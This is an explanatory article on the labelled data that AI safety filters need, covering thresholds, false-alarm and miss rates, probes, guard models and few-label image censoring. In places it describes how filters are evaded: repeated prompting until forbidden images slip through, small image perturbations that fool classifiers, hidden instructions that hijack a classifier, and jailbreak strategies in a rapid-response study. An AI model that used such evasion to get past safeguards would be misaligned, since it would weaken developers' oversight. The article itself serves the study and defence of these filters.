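# How many labels a safety filter needs, and what wrong labels do to it

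## What is a safety filter, and what do labels decide in it?

A safety filter is a classifier that scores a user's request to a generative model, the model's output, or the two together. A higher score means that the item more closely resembles content the developer's policy forbids. Content is "harmful" here if that policy forbids it and "harmless" otherwise. If an item scores above a threshold, the system intervenes instead of simply letting it pass. In ChatGPT's image generator, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), text classifiers check the request before the image is generated, and a model trained to reason about content policy checks the finished image before the user sees it.

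The developer writes the policy in words, but most filters learn it from examples that a person or another model has labeled "harmful" or "harmless". These labels cost money and some are wrong, so it matters what depends on them.

### From an item to an action

Several kinds of model can produce the score. A dedicated classifier produces it directly. For example, OpenAI's free moderation service returns a score and a yes/no flag for each of 13 categories, such as harassment or self-harm (OpenAI, *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers*, 2026). A guard model is a language model trained or prompted to serve as a filter. It produces words, so getting a score takes an extra step. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) compares the probabilities the model gives to "Safe" and "Unsafe" as its next word. A probe is a small classifier, often linear, trained on a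 larger model's internal activations. These are numbers the larger model computes anyway while it processes text, so a probe needs very little extra computation. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to spot requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google has since put probes of this kind into service.

At any threshold, the filter makes two kinds of error. The miss rate is the share of harmful items that it lets through. If 10 of 200 harmful items pass, the miss rate is 5%, and recall, which is one minus the miss rate, is 95%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it blocks. If it blocks 10 of 1,000 harmless items, the false-alarm rate is 1%. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds falsealarms, and only a better score can reduce both. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says it deliberately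 made this trade in the cybersecurity filters on Claude Fable 5. It widened what it calls the safety margin, a band of mostly benign requests that the filters block in order to catch more of the dangerous ones.

A system can respond to a high score by blocking, which is the bluntest option, or by steering. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that some flagged requests go to a less capable model, which answers in the same conversation, while attempts to extract Claude's hidden reasoning are blocked outright. An image generator can also use the filter's score to steer a picture away from harmful content while generating it.

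A third option is to escalate doubtful cases, which requires two thresholds. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) uses a rule that blocks items scoring above 0.5 plus a margin, allows those below 0.5 minus the same margin, and passes the rest to a stronger classifier. With a margin of 0.2, an item scoring 0.6 goes to the stronger classifier. Kramár's team found that a probe that sent about 8% of prompts to a language model had a lower error rate than the probe or the language model alone, though with wide error bars. Escalation also makes false alarms in the first stage less disruptive. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* points out that a first stage that uses little compute can tolerate more of them, because a harmless item that it flags goes to another check without the user noticing.

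### Where labels enter

Labels enter first in training. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Legilimens*, write the task of moderation as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(X,y)\sim D}\; \mathcal{L}\big(M_\theta(X),\, y\big)$$

where $X$ is the text, $y$ its label, $D$ the labelled dataset and $M_\theta$ the filter with adjustable parameters $\theta$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is large when the filter's output is far from the label, and training adjusts $\theta$ to make it small on average. The policy itself appears nowhere in the formula. Whatever the labels happen to reward, the filter learns, and this can go wrong even when each label is right. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, an account of OpenAI's moderation system, noticed that their filter could mark the bare phrase "all immigrants" as hateful. The training set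 held 21 examples with that phrase, and 17 of them were hateful.

The next step is to choose the threshold. Kramár and colleagues do this on a labelled set that shares no prompts with the training set. They minimise a weighted sum of errors in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a miss. The weights are a value judgement that labels can't settle, but labels let developers estimate the weighted error at each possible threshold. Another common method fixes the false-alarm rate in advance and accepts whatever miss rate follows. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares filters whose thresholds all give a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, a collection of real user conversations. Setting thresholds this way takes few labels as long as nearly all of those conversations are harmless.

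A threshold set from few examples is unreliable. *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks* (2026) tests an alarm that should go off when hidden instructions in the input hijack a text classifier. The threshold is set so that about 5% of clean inputs trigger the alarm. In one experiment, the threshold was set repeatedly, each time from 100 clean inputs drawn from a pool of 500, while the classifier and the test items stayed the same. In 95% of the draws, the alarm missed between 24% and 64% of hijacks.

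Wrong labels can also put the threshold in the wrong place. Suppose a developer wants a 1% false-alarm rate and has 1,000 items labelled harmless. The developer sets the threshold just below the tenth-highest score. If ten of the items are really harmful and the filter correctly scores them highest, they take up all ten allowed false alarms, and the threshold ends up above every harmless item in the set. The filter will then miss harmful items that a correctly placed threshold would have caught. A correct threshold also doesn't stay correct forever. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) uses "operating point" for the pair of error rates that a frozen threshold gives, and measures how the pair changes when the developer updates the underlying model.

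Finally, labels decide what counts as an error when a filter is tested. OpenAI tested the image generator with prompts written to provoke forbidden pictures, which produced 3,112 images. A grader model labeled each image ten times, and by consensus 685 broke the policy. The filters on request and picture together caught 658 of those and missed 27, a miss rate of 3.9%. The system card reports 99.1% "safe output" because those 27 images are 0.9% of everything generated. In the generator's slower "thinking" mode, so few pictures broke the policy that OpenAI ran the prompts again to collect enough to measure recall.

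The count of 685 leaves out any harmful picture that both the grader and the filter took for harmless, so the true miss rate could be higher than 3.9%. It could also be lower, if some of the 27 were harmless pictures that the grader mislabelled as harmful. OpenAI acknowledges in its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* that automated policy labels may contain errors. Kramár and colleagues suspect that labelling errors partly explain why their probes performed poorly on some attacks.

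### One million outputs

The effect of a filter's error rates depends on the prevalence, the share of all items that are harmful, which is usually low in real traffic. For example, a filter with a miss rate of 5% and a false-alarm rate of 1% might screen a million outputs with a prevalence of 1%.

| | Blocked | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Harmless | 9,900 | 980,100 | 990,000 |
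| Total | 19,400 | 980,600 | 1,000,000 |

The filter stops 9,500 harmful outputs and lets 500 through. It also blocks 9,900 harmless ones, so about half of its blocks are wrong. Precision is the share of blocked items that really are harmful, here 9,500 out of 19,400, or 49%. With $\pi$ for prevalence, $m$ for the miss rate and $f$ for the false-alarm rate:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi(1-m)}{\pi(1-m) + (1-\pi)f}$$

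$$\text{harmful share of what passes} = \frac{\pi m}{\pi m + (1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

The second formula gives 500 out of 980,600, or 0.05%. About one in 2,000 outputs that pass the filter is harmful, compared with one in 100 without the filter. When harm is rare, this share is close to $\pi m$, so the false-alarm rate hardly affects it. But precision depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. Most blocks are correct only if $(1-\pi)f$ is smaller than $\pi(1-m)$, so when harm is rare, the false-alarm rate must be below the prevalence.

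That condition is hard to meet. Markov and colleagues found self-harm content in 0.04% of sampled user prompts. At that prevalence, the same filter would stop 380 harmful items per million and block 9,996 harmless ones, so only about one block in 27 would be right. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives a similar calculation for a detector that catches 90% of attacks with 1% false alarms. When the share of attacks drops from 1% to 0.1%, the detector's precision falls from 47.6% to 8.3%, and restoring it requires a tenfold cut in false alarms. Whether 8.3% is tolerable depends on how much trouble a false alarm causes. An extra phone call before a large bank transfer is a smaller nuisance than a refused conversation.

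### Single-number scores

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is nearly useless for judging a filter when harms are rare. The filter in the table is 98.96% accurate, slightly below the 99% that a filter would score by passing everything.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it doesn't count harmless items correctly passed. In the table, precision is 0.49 and recall is 0.95, which makes F1 about 0.65. Because precision depends on prevalence, F1 does too. On a test set with 10,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless items, the same filter with the same error rates would reach 0.97. An F1 from a balanced benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how many blocks will be wrong in service.

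AUC avoids this because it does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one. If three harmful items score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the harmful item scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so AUC is 0.83. Prevalence does not affect AUC. But AUC gives weight to thresholds that no one would use, including those that block a third of all harmless traffic.

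For a filter in service, it is more informative to set a false-alarm rate users would tolerate and measure the recall at that rate. Chegini and colleagues did this for a guard model that reasons in writing before it answers. Averaged over nine benchmark results, it caught 76.9% of harmful items at the default threshold of 0.5 but raised false alarms on 15.3% of harmless ones. When the threshold was tightened to allow 1% false alarms, recall fell to 13.8%. The same base model without the written reasoning had lower overall accuracy but kept 40.0% recall at 1% false alarms. Reasoning had pushed most scores close to 0 or 1, including the mistaken ones, so a stricter threshold could no longer separate false alarms from correct ones.

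### Wrong labels and honest disagreement

Since labels feed every one of these numbers, developers need some check on the labels themselves. The usual check is to have two people label the same items and see how often they agree. With rare harms raw agreement flatters them, for the same reason that accuracy flatters a filter. Say each of two raters marks 10 of 100 outputs as harmful, and only 5 of these are the same outputs. They agree on 90 items, but two people who marked 10% at random would agree on 82. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

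$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the chance agreement. Zero means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. Markov and colleagues ran into this problem when auditing their labellers, and dropped plain agreement. For each category their auditors relabelled 10 items that labellers had marked as harmful and 10 that the model scored above 50%, and the team computed F1 from those.

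Low agreement among annotators can come from label noise or from honest disagreement. Label noise means labels that differ from what a careful application of the policy would give, whether the errors are spread evenly or concentrated on the hard items. Honest disagreement means that two careful people read the same policy and reach different answers. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, give the example of a ban on "offensive language" that doesn't specify whether a teacher may quote it. They recommend quality control for errors, clearer wording for ambiguous policies, and deliberation where people hold different values, and they object that a majority vote treats all of these alike. They also admit that ambiguity is hard to separate from differences in values, since any clearer wording has to pick a side. High agreement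 doesn't guarantee correct labels either. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, warn that annotators may agree because they all misread the concept in the same way.

### Why there is no single number

The minimum number of labels depends partly on the error rate the developer requires. With 100 harmful test items, one miss changes the measured miss rate by one percentage point. A hundred items are therefore enough to distinguish a filter that misses 5% from one that misses 40%, but far too few to distinguish 0.1% from 0.5%.

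Prevalence affects how many prompts a team has to label to find enough harmful examples. Hateful content with threats made up 0.017% of the prompts that Markov and colleagues sampled. At that rate, a team labelling prompts at random would have to label nearly 600,000 to collect 100 examples. At a prevalence of 1%, it would have to label about 10,000.

The number of labels a filter needs also depends on what the underlying model has already learned. The filter in *Legilimens* is a network of one to three layers, with as few as 8,000 parameters, that uses features the chatbot has already computed. Wu and colleagues report that it also works with only a handful of training examples. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a guard model that takes the written policy as input each time it is used, so a new policy needs no new training labels. It reaches an F1 of 82.9% on OpenAI's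 2022 moderation test set. However, OpenAI has observed that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can do better than this model, and recommends considering one for more complex risks. A developer who skips the training labels still needs labelled items from its own traffic to measure how often the guard model is wrong.

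## Can a few minutes of labelling keep unwanted images out?

A filter for one narrow, visible feature can need very few labels. Yoon, Myoung and colleagues removed most of the unwanted images in five image-generation tasks after two to fifteen minutes of labelling per task (*Censored Sampling of Diffusion Models Using 3 Minutes of Human Feedback*, 2023). The generators are now old (the most capable was Stable Diffusion 1.4), but the experiments show the link between label counts and results unusually clearly.

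### Steering the generator

The generators were diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step until an image remains. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the generator produces image $x$, and $r(x)$ the probability that a person would find $x$ acceptable. A high $r$ is therefore good, whereas a high filter score is usually bad. The goal is to sample from

$$p_{\text{censor}}(x) \propto p(x)\,r(x)$$

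Each image's new probability is its old probability multiplied by $r$, rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one. Suppose 10% of a generator's images are unwanted, and $r$ is 0.05 for these and 0.95 for the rest. The unwanted images then have weight 0.005 and the others 0.855, so the unwanted share falls to 0.6%. The acceptable images stay as common relative to each other as before.

People supply yes/no labels, and a small classifier trained on them estimates $r$. In guided sampling, this classifier takes part in every denoising step. It computes which small changes to the image would raise $r$ fastest, and the sampler adds those changes to the ones the generator was going to make anyway. This works because the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

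$$\nabla \log p_{\text{censor}}(x) = \nabla \log p(x) + \nabla \log r(x)$$

Here $\nabla$ gives the direction of fastest increase. The diffusion model already supplies the first term, so only the second has to be learned from labels. Yoon and colleagues multiplied the second term by a weight between 1 and 5 to strengthen the steering.

A classifier trained on clean images guides the sampler poorly while the image is still mostly noise, so for two of the tasks the team trained the classifier on noised copies of the labelled images. For the other three, the sampler predicted the finished image at each step and the classifier scored that prediction. This method has no mathematical guarantee, but it can use an ordinary image network that someone else has already trained. To get the best results, the sampler also had to repeat each denoising step several times and, in some tasks, push the predicted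 image further towards a high $r$.

Guided sampling saves compute because it doesn't require retraining the generator, but anyone who receives the generator can leave the guidance out. Kong and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Data Redaction from Pre-trained GANs*, had a similar goal, which was to stop an older type of image generator from producing a set of forbidden outputs. They changed the generator itself, partly because a third party who receives a generator and a separate filter can leave out the filter.

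### Making a few positives go further

In four of the five tasks, unwanted images were the minority, so labelling a random batch gave few of them and many acceptable images. For each of these tasks, Yoon and colleagues trained five classifiers on the same unwanted images, each with its own random draw of equally many acceptable ones. The final $r$ is the product of the five scores, so a single low score pulls it down. If all five classifiers give 0.9, the product is 0.59, but if one gives 0.1 instead, it is 0.07.

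The gain came from using five classifiers and refinement steps rather than from adding clean images. A single classifier trained on 30 watermarked church images and 30 clean ones left watermarks in 3.02% of images. With the same watermarked images and about 150 clean ones, a single classifier did slightly worse, at 3.84%. Five classifiers sharing that larger set reduced the rate to 1.36%, and adding refinement steps lowered it to 0.76%. On two other tasks, the extra clean images helped a single classifier a little, but the group of five beat both single classifiers on every task.

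In the remaining task, by contrast, most pictures were unwanted. The generator was meant to draw tench, a fish that people mostly photograph while holding up their catch, and 68.6% of its pictures contained a human face. The team labelled pictures in rounds. They trained a classifier on 10 pictures with faces and 10 without, generated new pictures under its guidance, labelled 10 more of each, and retrained on all the labels so far. Any faces in the new pictures are ones the current classifier failed to prevent, so the next classifier is trained on those failures. The share of pictures with faces fell to 17.8% after one round, 7.5% after two and 2.2% after three. Labelling the same number of pictures all at once, 30 of each kind, left faces in 6.8%.

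A few minutes of labelling were enough for the three harder tasks because they also relied on ResNet18, a network that had already learned to recognise objects from ImageNet. ImageNet contains more than a million photographs, which other people had spent years labelling. For generated bedrooms that looked "broken", the team tried training a classifier from scratch. It fitted its training images perfectly, but on new ones it recognised only 71% of the broken bedrooms and 43% of the good ones. The generator produced 15.7% broken bedrooms with this classifier's guidance, no better than the 12.6% it produced without guidance.

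| Unwanted feature | Positives used | All labels | Labelling time | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 7 with a crossbar | 10 | about 100 | under 2 min | 11.9% | 0.42% |
| Watermark on a church | 30 | not given | about 3 min | 11.4% | 0.76% |
| Human face in a tench picture | 30 | at least 60 | up to 3 min | 68.6% | 1.0% |
| Broken bedroom | 100 | about 900 | about 15 min | 12.6% | 1.36% |
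| Text embedded in a photo of a person | 100 | about 600 | up to 5 min | 23.7% | 1.24% |

The rates are averages over five trials of 500 images each, or 1,000 for the tench. People checked the images by eye, which required thousands of labels, far more than training did.

### Guiding compared with rejecting

Rejection sampling is a simpler way to use the classifier. It generates images without guidance and discards those that score below a threshold. Yoon and colleagues tested it on the tench task with the classifier from the first round. Faces remained in 32.0% of accepted images at a threshold of 0.5 and in 29.8% at 0.8, and the sampler accepted only about a quarter of what it generated. Guided sampling with the same classifier left faces in 17.8% of images. This is the fair figure to compare with rejection sampling, because the 1.0% in the table took two more rounds of labels and the refinement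 steps.

The acceptance rates also show how well the classifier would work as an ordinary blocking filter. Of 1,000 generated tench pictures, 686 have faces. At a threshold of 0.5, 282 pictures pass, of which about 90 have faces and 192 don't. The classifier misses 13% of the pictures with faces and blocks 39% of those without. For the bedrooms, at a threshold of 0.8, the same calculation gives a miss rate of about 10% and a false-alarm rate of about 38%, even after 900 labels. The high false-alarm rates are partly deliberate, because training counted an error on an unwanted image ten times as heavily as an error on an acceptable one. Still, a filter that blocks more than a third of acceptable images would be unusable in most products.

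Guided sampling did not always do better than rejection. On the bedrooms, guided sampling without refinement left 4.56% broken images, while rejection left 4.16% at a threshold of 0.5 and 2.30% at 0.8. Adding refinement steps lowered the rate for guided sampling to 1.36%. Those steps require extra computation, but so does rejection, which threw away almost half of all finished images at the stricter threshold.

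False alarms are also harder to see in guided sampling. If the classifier wrongly scores some kind of acceptable bedroom as unwanted, the generator produces fewer bedrooms of that kind, and nobody receives a refusal. Yoon and colleagues judged variety by looking at the images and did not measure it.

A later theoretical paper, *Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026), gives a reason to worry about this. It proves that guidance that estimates the finished image's score from a few simulated endings at each step doesn't sample from the intended reweighted distribution, even in very simple cases. Within a cluster of similar images, the samples are too concentrated around the highest-scoring ones. In one example, the correct distribution keeps a third of the original variance, but guidance with one simulated ending keeps 14%, and simulating more endings narrows the gap only slowly.

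Guidance can also fail to move samples from one cluster to another. Dandapanthula and Boffi consider two well-separated clusters of equal size, one acceptable and one not, with a score that is flat inside each and jumps between them. Guidance has no slope to follow inside a cluster, so half of the guided samples end up in the wrong one however large the penalty is. Generating $n$ samples and keeping the one that scores highest gives a sample in the right cluster with probability $1 - 2^{-n}$, which is 97% for five samples. A very confident classifier can thus be good at rejecting images even when it is useless for steering them, so a developer who has the resources has reason to use both guidance and rejection.

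The proofs do not cover all of the 2023 experiments. For the sevens and the tench, the classifier was trained on noised images to estimate how likely the finished image was to be acceptable, which is the quantity that correct guidance requires. For the churches, bedrooms and embedded text, the classifier scored a single predicted image. This shortcut is close to the one in the proofs, so similar distortions are plausible.

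### Positives needed, divided by prevalence

The label counts in the table follow a simple pattern. If training takes $P$ positives, and a share $\pi$ of the generator's images are unwanted, then labelling images at random takes about

$$N \approx \frac{P}{\pi}$$

labels. For the crossed sevens this gives 10 / 0.119, or 84, and the team needed about 100. For the bedrooms it gives 794 against a reported 900 or so, and for embedded text 422 against 600. The rule comes out somewhat low each time, but it gets the scale right.

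Yoon and colleagues labelled in rounds only for the tench because, once a filter has cut the unwanted share to 1%, finding ten more positives takes about 1,000 labels, which they considered too many. Even on the tench task, each round took more labels than the one before. Finding ten faces takes about 56 labels when 17.8% of the pictures have one, and about 133 when 7.5% do.

All five tasks began with more than 11% unwanted images. If forbidden images were as rare as self-harm content was in the prompts that Markov and colleagues sampled (0.04%), finding ten would take about 25,000 labels. At the bedroom task's speed of about one image per second, that would take seven hours, compared with the "3 minutes" in the paper's title. Finding a hundred would take about 70 hours. This increase comes entirely from the low prevalence and would occur even if the classifier were just as easy to train.

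Developers can avoid much of the work by finding positives outside the generator's output. Yoon and colleagues replaced the generator's watermarked church images with 30 screenshots from the website of Shutterstock, the stock-photo company whose watermark they wanted to remove. The share of images with watermarks fell from 11.4% to 1.4%, compared with 0.76% when the positives came from the generator. The screenshots therefore worked nearly as well, at least for a feature that looks much the same everywhere.

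Searching does not find plenty of examples for every category, however. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) describes a dataset for guard models that judge images and text together, with images retrieved separately for each of 55 kinds of content. The dataset holds 528,916 judgments of requests, but only 3,103, or 0.59%, concern radicalisation. Rare types can also be left out of the definition of an unwanted image. The church generator sometimes produced other companies' watermarks, which Yoon and colleagues excluded because they were too rare.

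### From watermarks to harmful content

None of the five features was harmful, and all were easy to define. The researchers who defined them also did the labelling. Even for "broken" bedrooms, the vaguest of the five, they wrote seven criteria, such as a bed without a clear rectangular shape, and listed exceptions, such as distorted text. Clean labels matter a great deal when there are so few positives, because one wrong label among ten affects a tenth of the classifier's examples of the unwanted feature.

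Some harmful content is just as easy to define. *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) collects yes/no labels for nudity, where annotators can follow clear guidelines. For an artist's style, where no such guidelines exist, it has people rank images instead. Many safety categories are closer to style than to nudity in how hard they are to define. For *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), three of the researchers labelled 12,932 images using written definitions of 11 categories, and their agreement was only moderate (kappa = 0.47).

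Nobody tried to defeat the classifiers in 2023, either. Four of the generators took no text prompt, and Stable Diffusion received the same one every time, "A photo of a human". Someone who wants forbidden images can try thousands of prompts and keep whatever gets through, so the images reaching the filter are no longer a random sample of the kind it was trained on. Attackers who can alter an image directly can also try to fool the filter that way. When Qu and colleagues added small, deliberately chosen changes to images, the classifiers trained from scratch, rather than built on a pre-trained network, were the easiest to fool.

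The method has also given weaker results in a different field. *Censored Sampling for Topology Design* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2025) applied it to a generator of load-bearing structures, where a typical failure is material that doesn't connect to its support. The classifiers often had fewer than 100 labels. The share of designs with such failures fell from 48.3% to 31.3%, then to 28.7% after a second round of labelling, though the second drop was well within the spread of the measurements. The classifier was a shallow network, and the paper mentions no pre-training for it, which may partly explain the weaker results. The task is also harder, since whether a design is valid depends on where the loads and supports are, while a watermark is unwanted in any church image.

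The "safe denoiser", a newer method from 2025 that *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026) adapts to text, needs no trained classifier. It steers each generation step away from a stored set of unsafe images, but somebody still has to collect those images and decide that they belong in the set.

### Image filters built on small labelled sets

Other researchers built general safety filters from small labelled sets, and independent researchers have since tested several of them. *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* (Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting, 2022) presented an early one, Q16, designed to find offensive images in large datasets. It uses CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions to place matching images and text close together. Without changing CLIP itself, Q16 learns two points in CLIP's text space, one for inappropriate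 content and one for acceptable content, and classifies an image by which point is closer. Q16 passed 90% accuracy with 60 labelled images and reached 96.3% with all 1,506 training images. An ordinary image network pre-trained on ImageNet reached between 78% and 85% with the full set.

The figure of 60 labels understates the work involved, because each label came from averaged ratings in a project with 2,716 raters. Schramowski and colleagues dropped every image with a middling rating, 1,267 out of 2,941, from both training and testing, so the accuracy figures cover only clear cases. They advised people to inspect what Q16 flags before removing anything. On ImageNet it flagged 40,501 images, and the most common classes among them were gas masks, guillotines and revolvers.

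A small set can also leave out whole categories. The images used to build Q16 contain almost no explicit nudity. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022) reports that Q16 does poorly on images with explicit nudity, and pairs it with NudeNet, a nudity detector. Many later studies have used the same pair.

Qu and colleagues tested Q16 and seven other classifiers on about 10,000 of their labelled images. Q16 missed 30.6% of the hateful images and wrongly flagged 16.6% of the harmless ones. They also tested MultiHeaded, a classifier that Qu's group had trained in 2023 on about 800 generated images. It also uses CLIP, with a small trained layer for each category. Its F1 was 0.757 for sexual content and 0.749 for shocking content, but 0.426 for violence and 0.292 for hate. Nudity looks similar from one image to the next, and so does gore, but hateful images often depend on symbols and references that a few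 hundred examples can't cover. GPT-4V, a large commercial model with more general knowledge, still reached only 0.423 on hate when working from written instructions alone.

The source of the labelled images also mattered. MultiHeaded was trained only on generated images, and its F1 for violence was 0.533 on generated images but 0.247 on real photographs. Q16 was trained on real images, and its F1 for hate was 0.641 on real images but 0.336 on generated ones. F1 also changes with the proportion of unwanted images in the test set, so the classifiers don't account for all of these gaps. A more direct test supports the same conclusion. Qu and colleagues took real sexual and violent images that the classifiers had caught and redrew them as oil paintings. The classifiers generally missed more of them as the painted style got stronger.

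*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compares three filters with human judgments on 400 images from newer generators. The 2023 classifier, trained on about 800 images, agreed with people on 73.5% of them, compared with 89.2% for a commercial moderation service and 59.0% for the safety checker that comes with Stable Diffusion. These agreement rates don't show how many of the disagreements were missed harms and how many were false alarms.

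Some recent work avoids training labels. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) asks a general vision-language model whether an image shows any of ten listed categories, because the existing classifiers could not handle categories such as propaganda. *ShieldCLIP* (2026) still uses two older filters, Q16 and NudeNet, to assign safety labels to the images in a new training set. Because those filters shaped the data, its evaluation adds a guard model that was not used to build the training set.

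## How many labels does a text filter need?

Researchers have reported good text filters trained on 80 labels, on 15, and in one case on a single example of each kind of attack. All of these filters start from a language model already trained on an enormous amount of text. To predict the next word well, the model has to distinguish threats, jokes and recipes, and its activations come to contain that information. The filter therefore needs labels only to learn which of these existing distinctions matter under the policy.

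A linear probe is the simplest case. If $h(x)$ is the list of activations for a text $x$ at one layer of the model, the probe computes

$$\text{score}(x) = w \cdot h(x) + b$$

and training adjusts only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The smallest model in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family has half a billion parameters, but each of its layers gives 896 activations, so the probe has 897 parameters. That is still far more than 15 labels can pin down, and countless choices of $w$ would fit 15 examples perfectly. A penalty on large weights selects one of them:

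$$\min_{w,\,b}\; \sum_i \big(y_i - w\cdot h(x_i) - b\big)^2 + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$$

Here $y_i$ is $+1$ for a harmful example and $-1$ for a harmless one, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. $w$ is always a weighted combination of the training examples' activations, so fitting it to 15 examples means determining at most 15 numbers. This works if the activations already separate harmful texts from harmless ones, but 15 labels won't create that separation if the model never learned the policy's distinction between them.

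### Soft prompts

*Towards Agile Text Classifiers for Everyone* (Mozes, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2023) left the language model unchanged and trained its prompt instead. A language model first converts each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers, called an embedding. In a soft prompt, the embeddings can take any values, not only those that correspond to real words, and training searches for the values that work best.

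The team put ten trainable embeddings in front of each text and compared the probabilities that the model gave to answers such as "yes" and "no". When the answer disagreed with the label, training nudged the embeddings to make the labeled answer more probable. For PaLM 62B, a 2022 Google model with 62 billion parameters, training changed only 81,920 numbers.

The main comparison is with BERT, an older and much smaller model that other researchers had retrained in full on 24,000 examples. The table gives F1 on three sets of offensive remarks. For the second set, crowdworkers wrote remarks that an existing classifier wrongly marked as safe. In the third, the offensive remark is the last line of a conversation.

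| Filter | Labels | Plain remarks | Remarks that fooled a classifier | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, retrained in full | 24,000 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| PaLM 62B, examples pasted into the prompt | 6 or 12 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| PaLM 62B, soft prompt | 80 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| PaLM 62B, soft prompt | 2,000 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| T5 XXL, soft prompt | 80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
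| T5 XXL, soft prompt | 2,000 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.48 |

With 80 labels, PaLM did better than BERT on two of the sets and about equally well on the third. But PaLM has more than 500 times as many parameters as BERT, so the comparison varies both the model and the number of labels. The choice of model matters a lot. With the same 80 labels, T5 XXL, which has 11 billion parameters, put nearly everything in the larger, harmless class and missed most of the offensive remarks. PaLM also kept improving up to 2,000 labels, so 80 were enough to compete with an older filter but too few to get the method's best results.

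The 80-label filter had a less clear advantage on a collection of newspaper comments labelled for seven attributes, such as hostility and sarcasm. Its AUC was higher than that of a fully trained BERT on three attributes, the same on one and lower on three.

The count of 80 leaves out the 500 labelled examples that Mozes and colleagues used to decide which of 20 training passes to keep for the remarks and the comments. They also drew equal numbers of positives and negatives, although fewer than 10% of the newspaper comments are positive for any given attribute. By the rule from the image experiments (positives needed divided by prevalence), a forum that started with unlabelled comments would have to label more than 400 to find the 40 positives.

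A third experiment was on detecting whether a chatbot's answer to a controversial question is neutral. With 80 labels, the AUC was 0.96. Three experts judged every answer, so the 80 labels took 240 judgments.

### Probes on a middle layer

In *Lightweight Safety Classification Using Pruned Language Models*, Sawtell, Masterman and colleagues (2024) trained the 897-parameter probe described above. They ran each text through only the first 12 of the Qwen model's 24 layers and fitted the probe's weights to the resulting activations. The probe reached a weighted F1 of 0.82 with five labelled examples and 0.87 with 15, and levelled off at 0.95 with more. Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores for harmful and harmless items, weighted by how common each is. On the same test, GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, scored 0.82, and Llama Guard 3 8B, a guard model from Meta, scored 0.71. Neither had been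 given any examples from the dataset.

The choice of layer can matter more than the number of labels. On another task, spotting messages that try to change a chatbot's intended behaviour, a probe on layer 12 needed 55 examples to outperform GPT-4o, while a probe on the first layer needed 900 and one on the last layer needed 1,000. Sawtell and colleagues suggest that the last layers specialise in predicting the next word, which a filter does not need to do. They compared the layers on a test set of about 1,700 labelled items, so a developer with only 55 labels would have struggled to tell which layer to use.

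A bigger problem with the figure of 15 is that all the harmful examples came from SALAD, a collection of unsafe questions assembled for testing chatbots, and all the harmless ones came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a record of real conversations. The two sources probably also differ in length, tone and typical subject. The test items came from the same two sources, so a probe that had learned to recognise the source rather than harm would still get nearly all of them right.

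The paper's results on a harder version of the task allow a partial check. The probe had to classify each text as safe or as one of 65 kinds of harm, all from SALAD, so recognising the source doesn't help to tell the kinds apart. The probe overtook GPT-4o with 35 examples, scoring 0.45 against 0.44. But half the test items are safe, so a probe that identified all of those and got every kind of harm wrong would score 0.50. About half of the 35 examples are also safe, which leaves most of the 65 categories with no examples. The result is therefore weak evidence that the probe learned anything about kinds of harm from a few dozen labels.

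The score rose to 0.72 with up to 3,000 labels, which requires distinguishing many kinds of harm. The activations therefore carry information about content, but it took far more than 15 labels to show this. A cleaner test of 15 labels would use harmful and harmless messages from the same source. LMSYS-Chat-1M could supply both, since it contains messages flagged as unsafe, which the team filtered out.

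The task with 55 examples doesn't have this flaw, since both classes came from one dataset. That makes 55 the safer figure from this study, though it applies only to one dataset and a well-chosen layer. Google's production probes use activations similarly, but their developers had to train them for much messier traffic.

### One real example and a thousand imitations

When an attack is new, a developer may have almost no positive examples of it. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested whether a language model could supply the missing examples. They took six known strategies for getting a chatbot to answer harmful requests and assumed the developer had caught one successful use of each.

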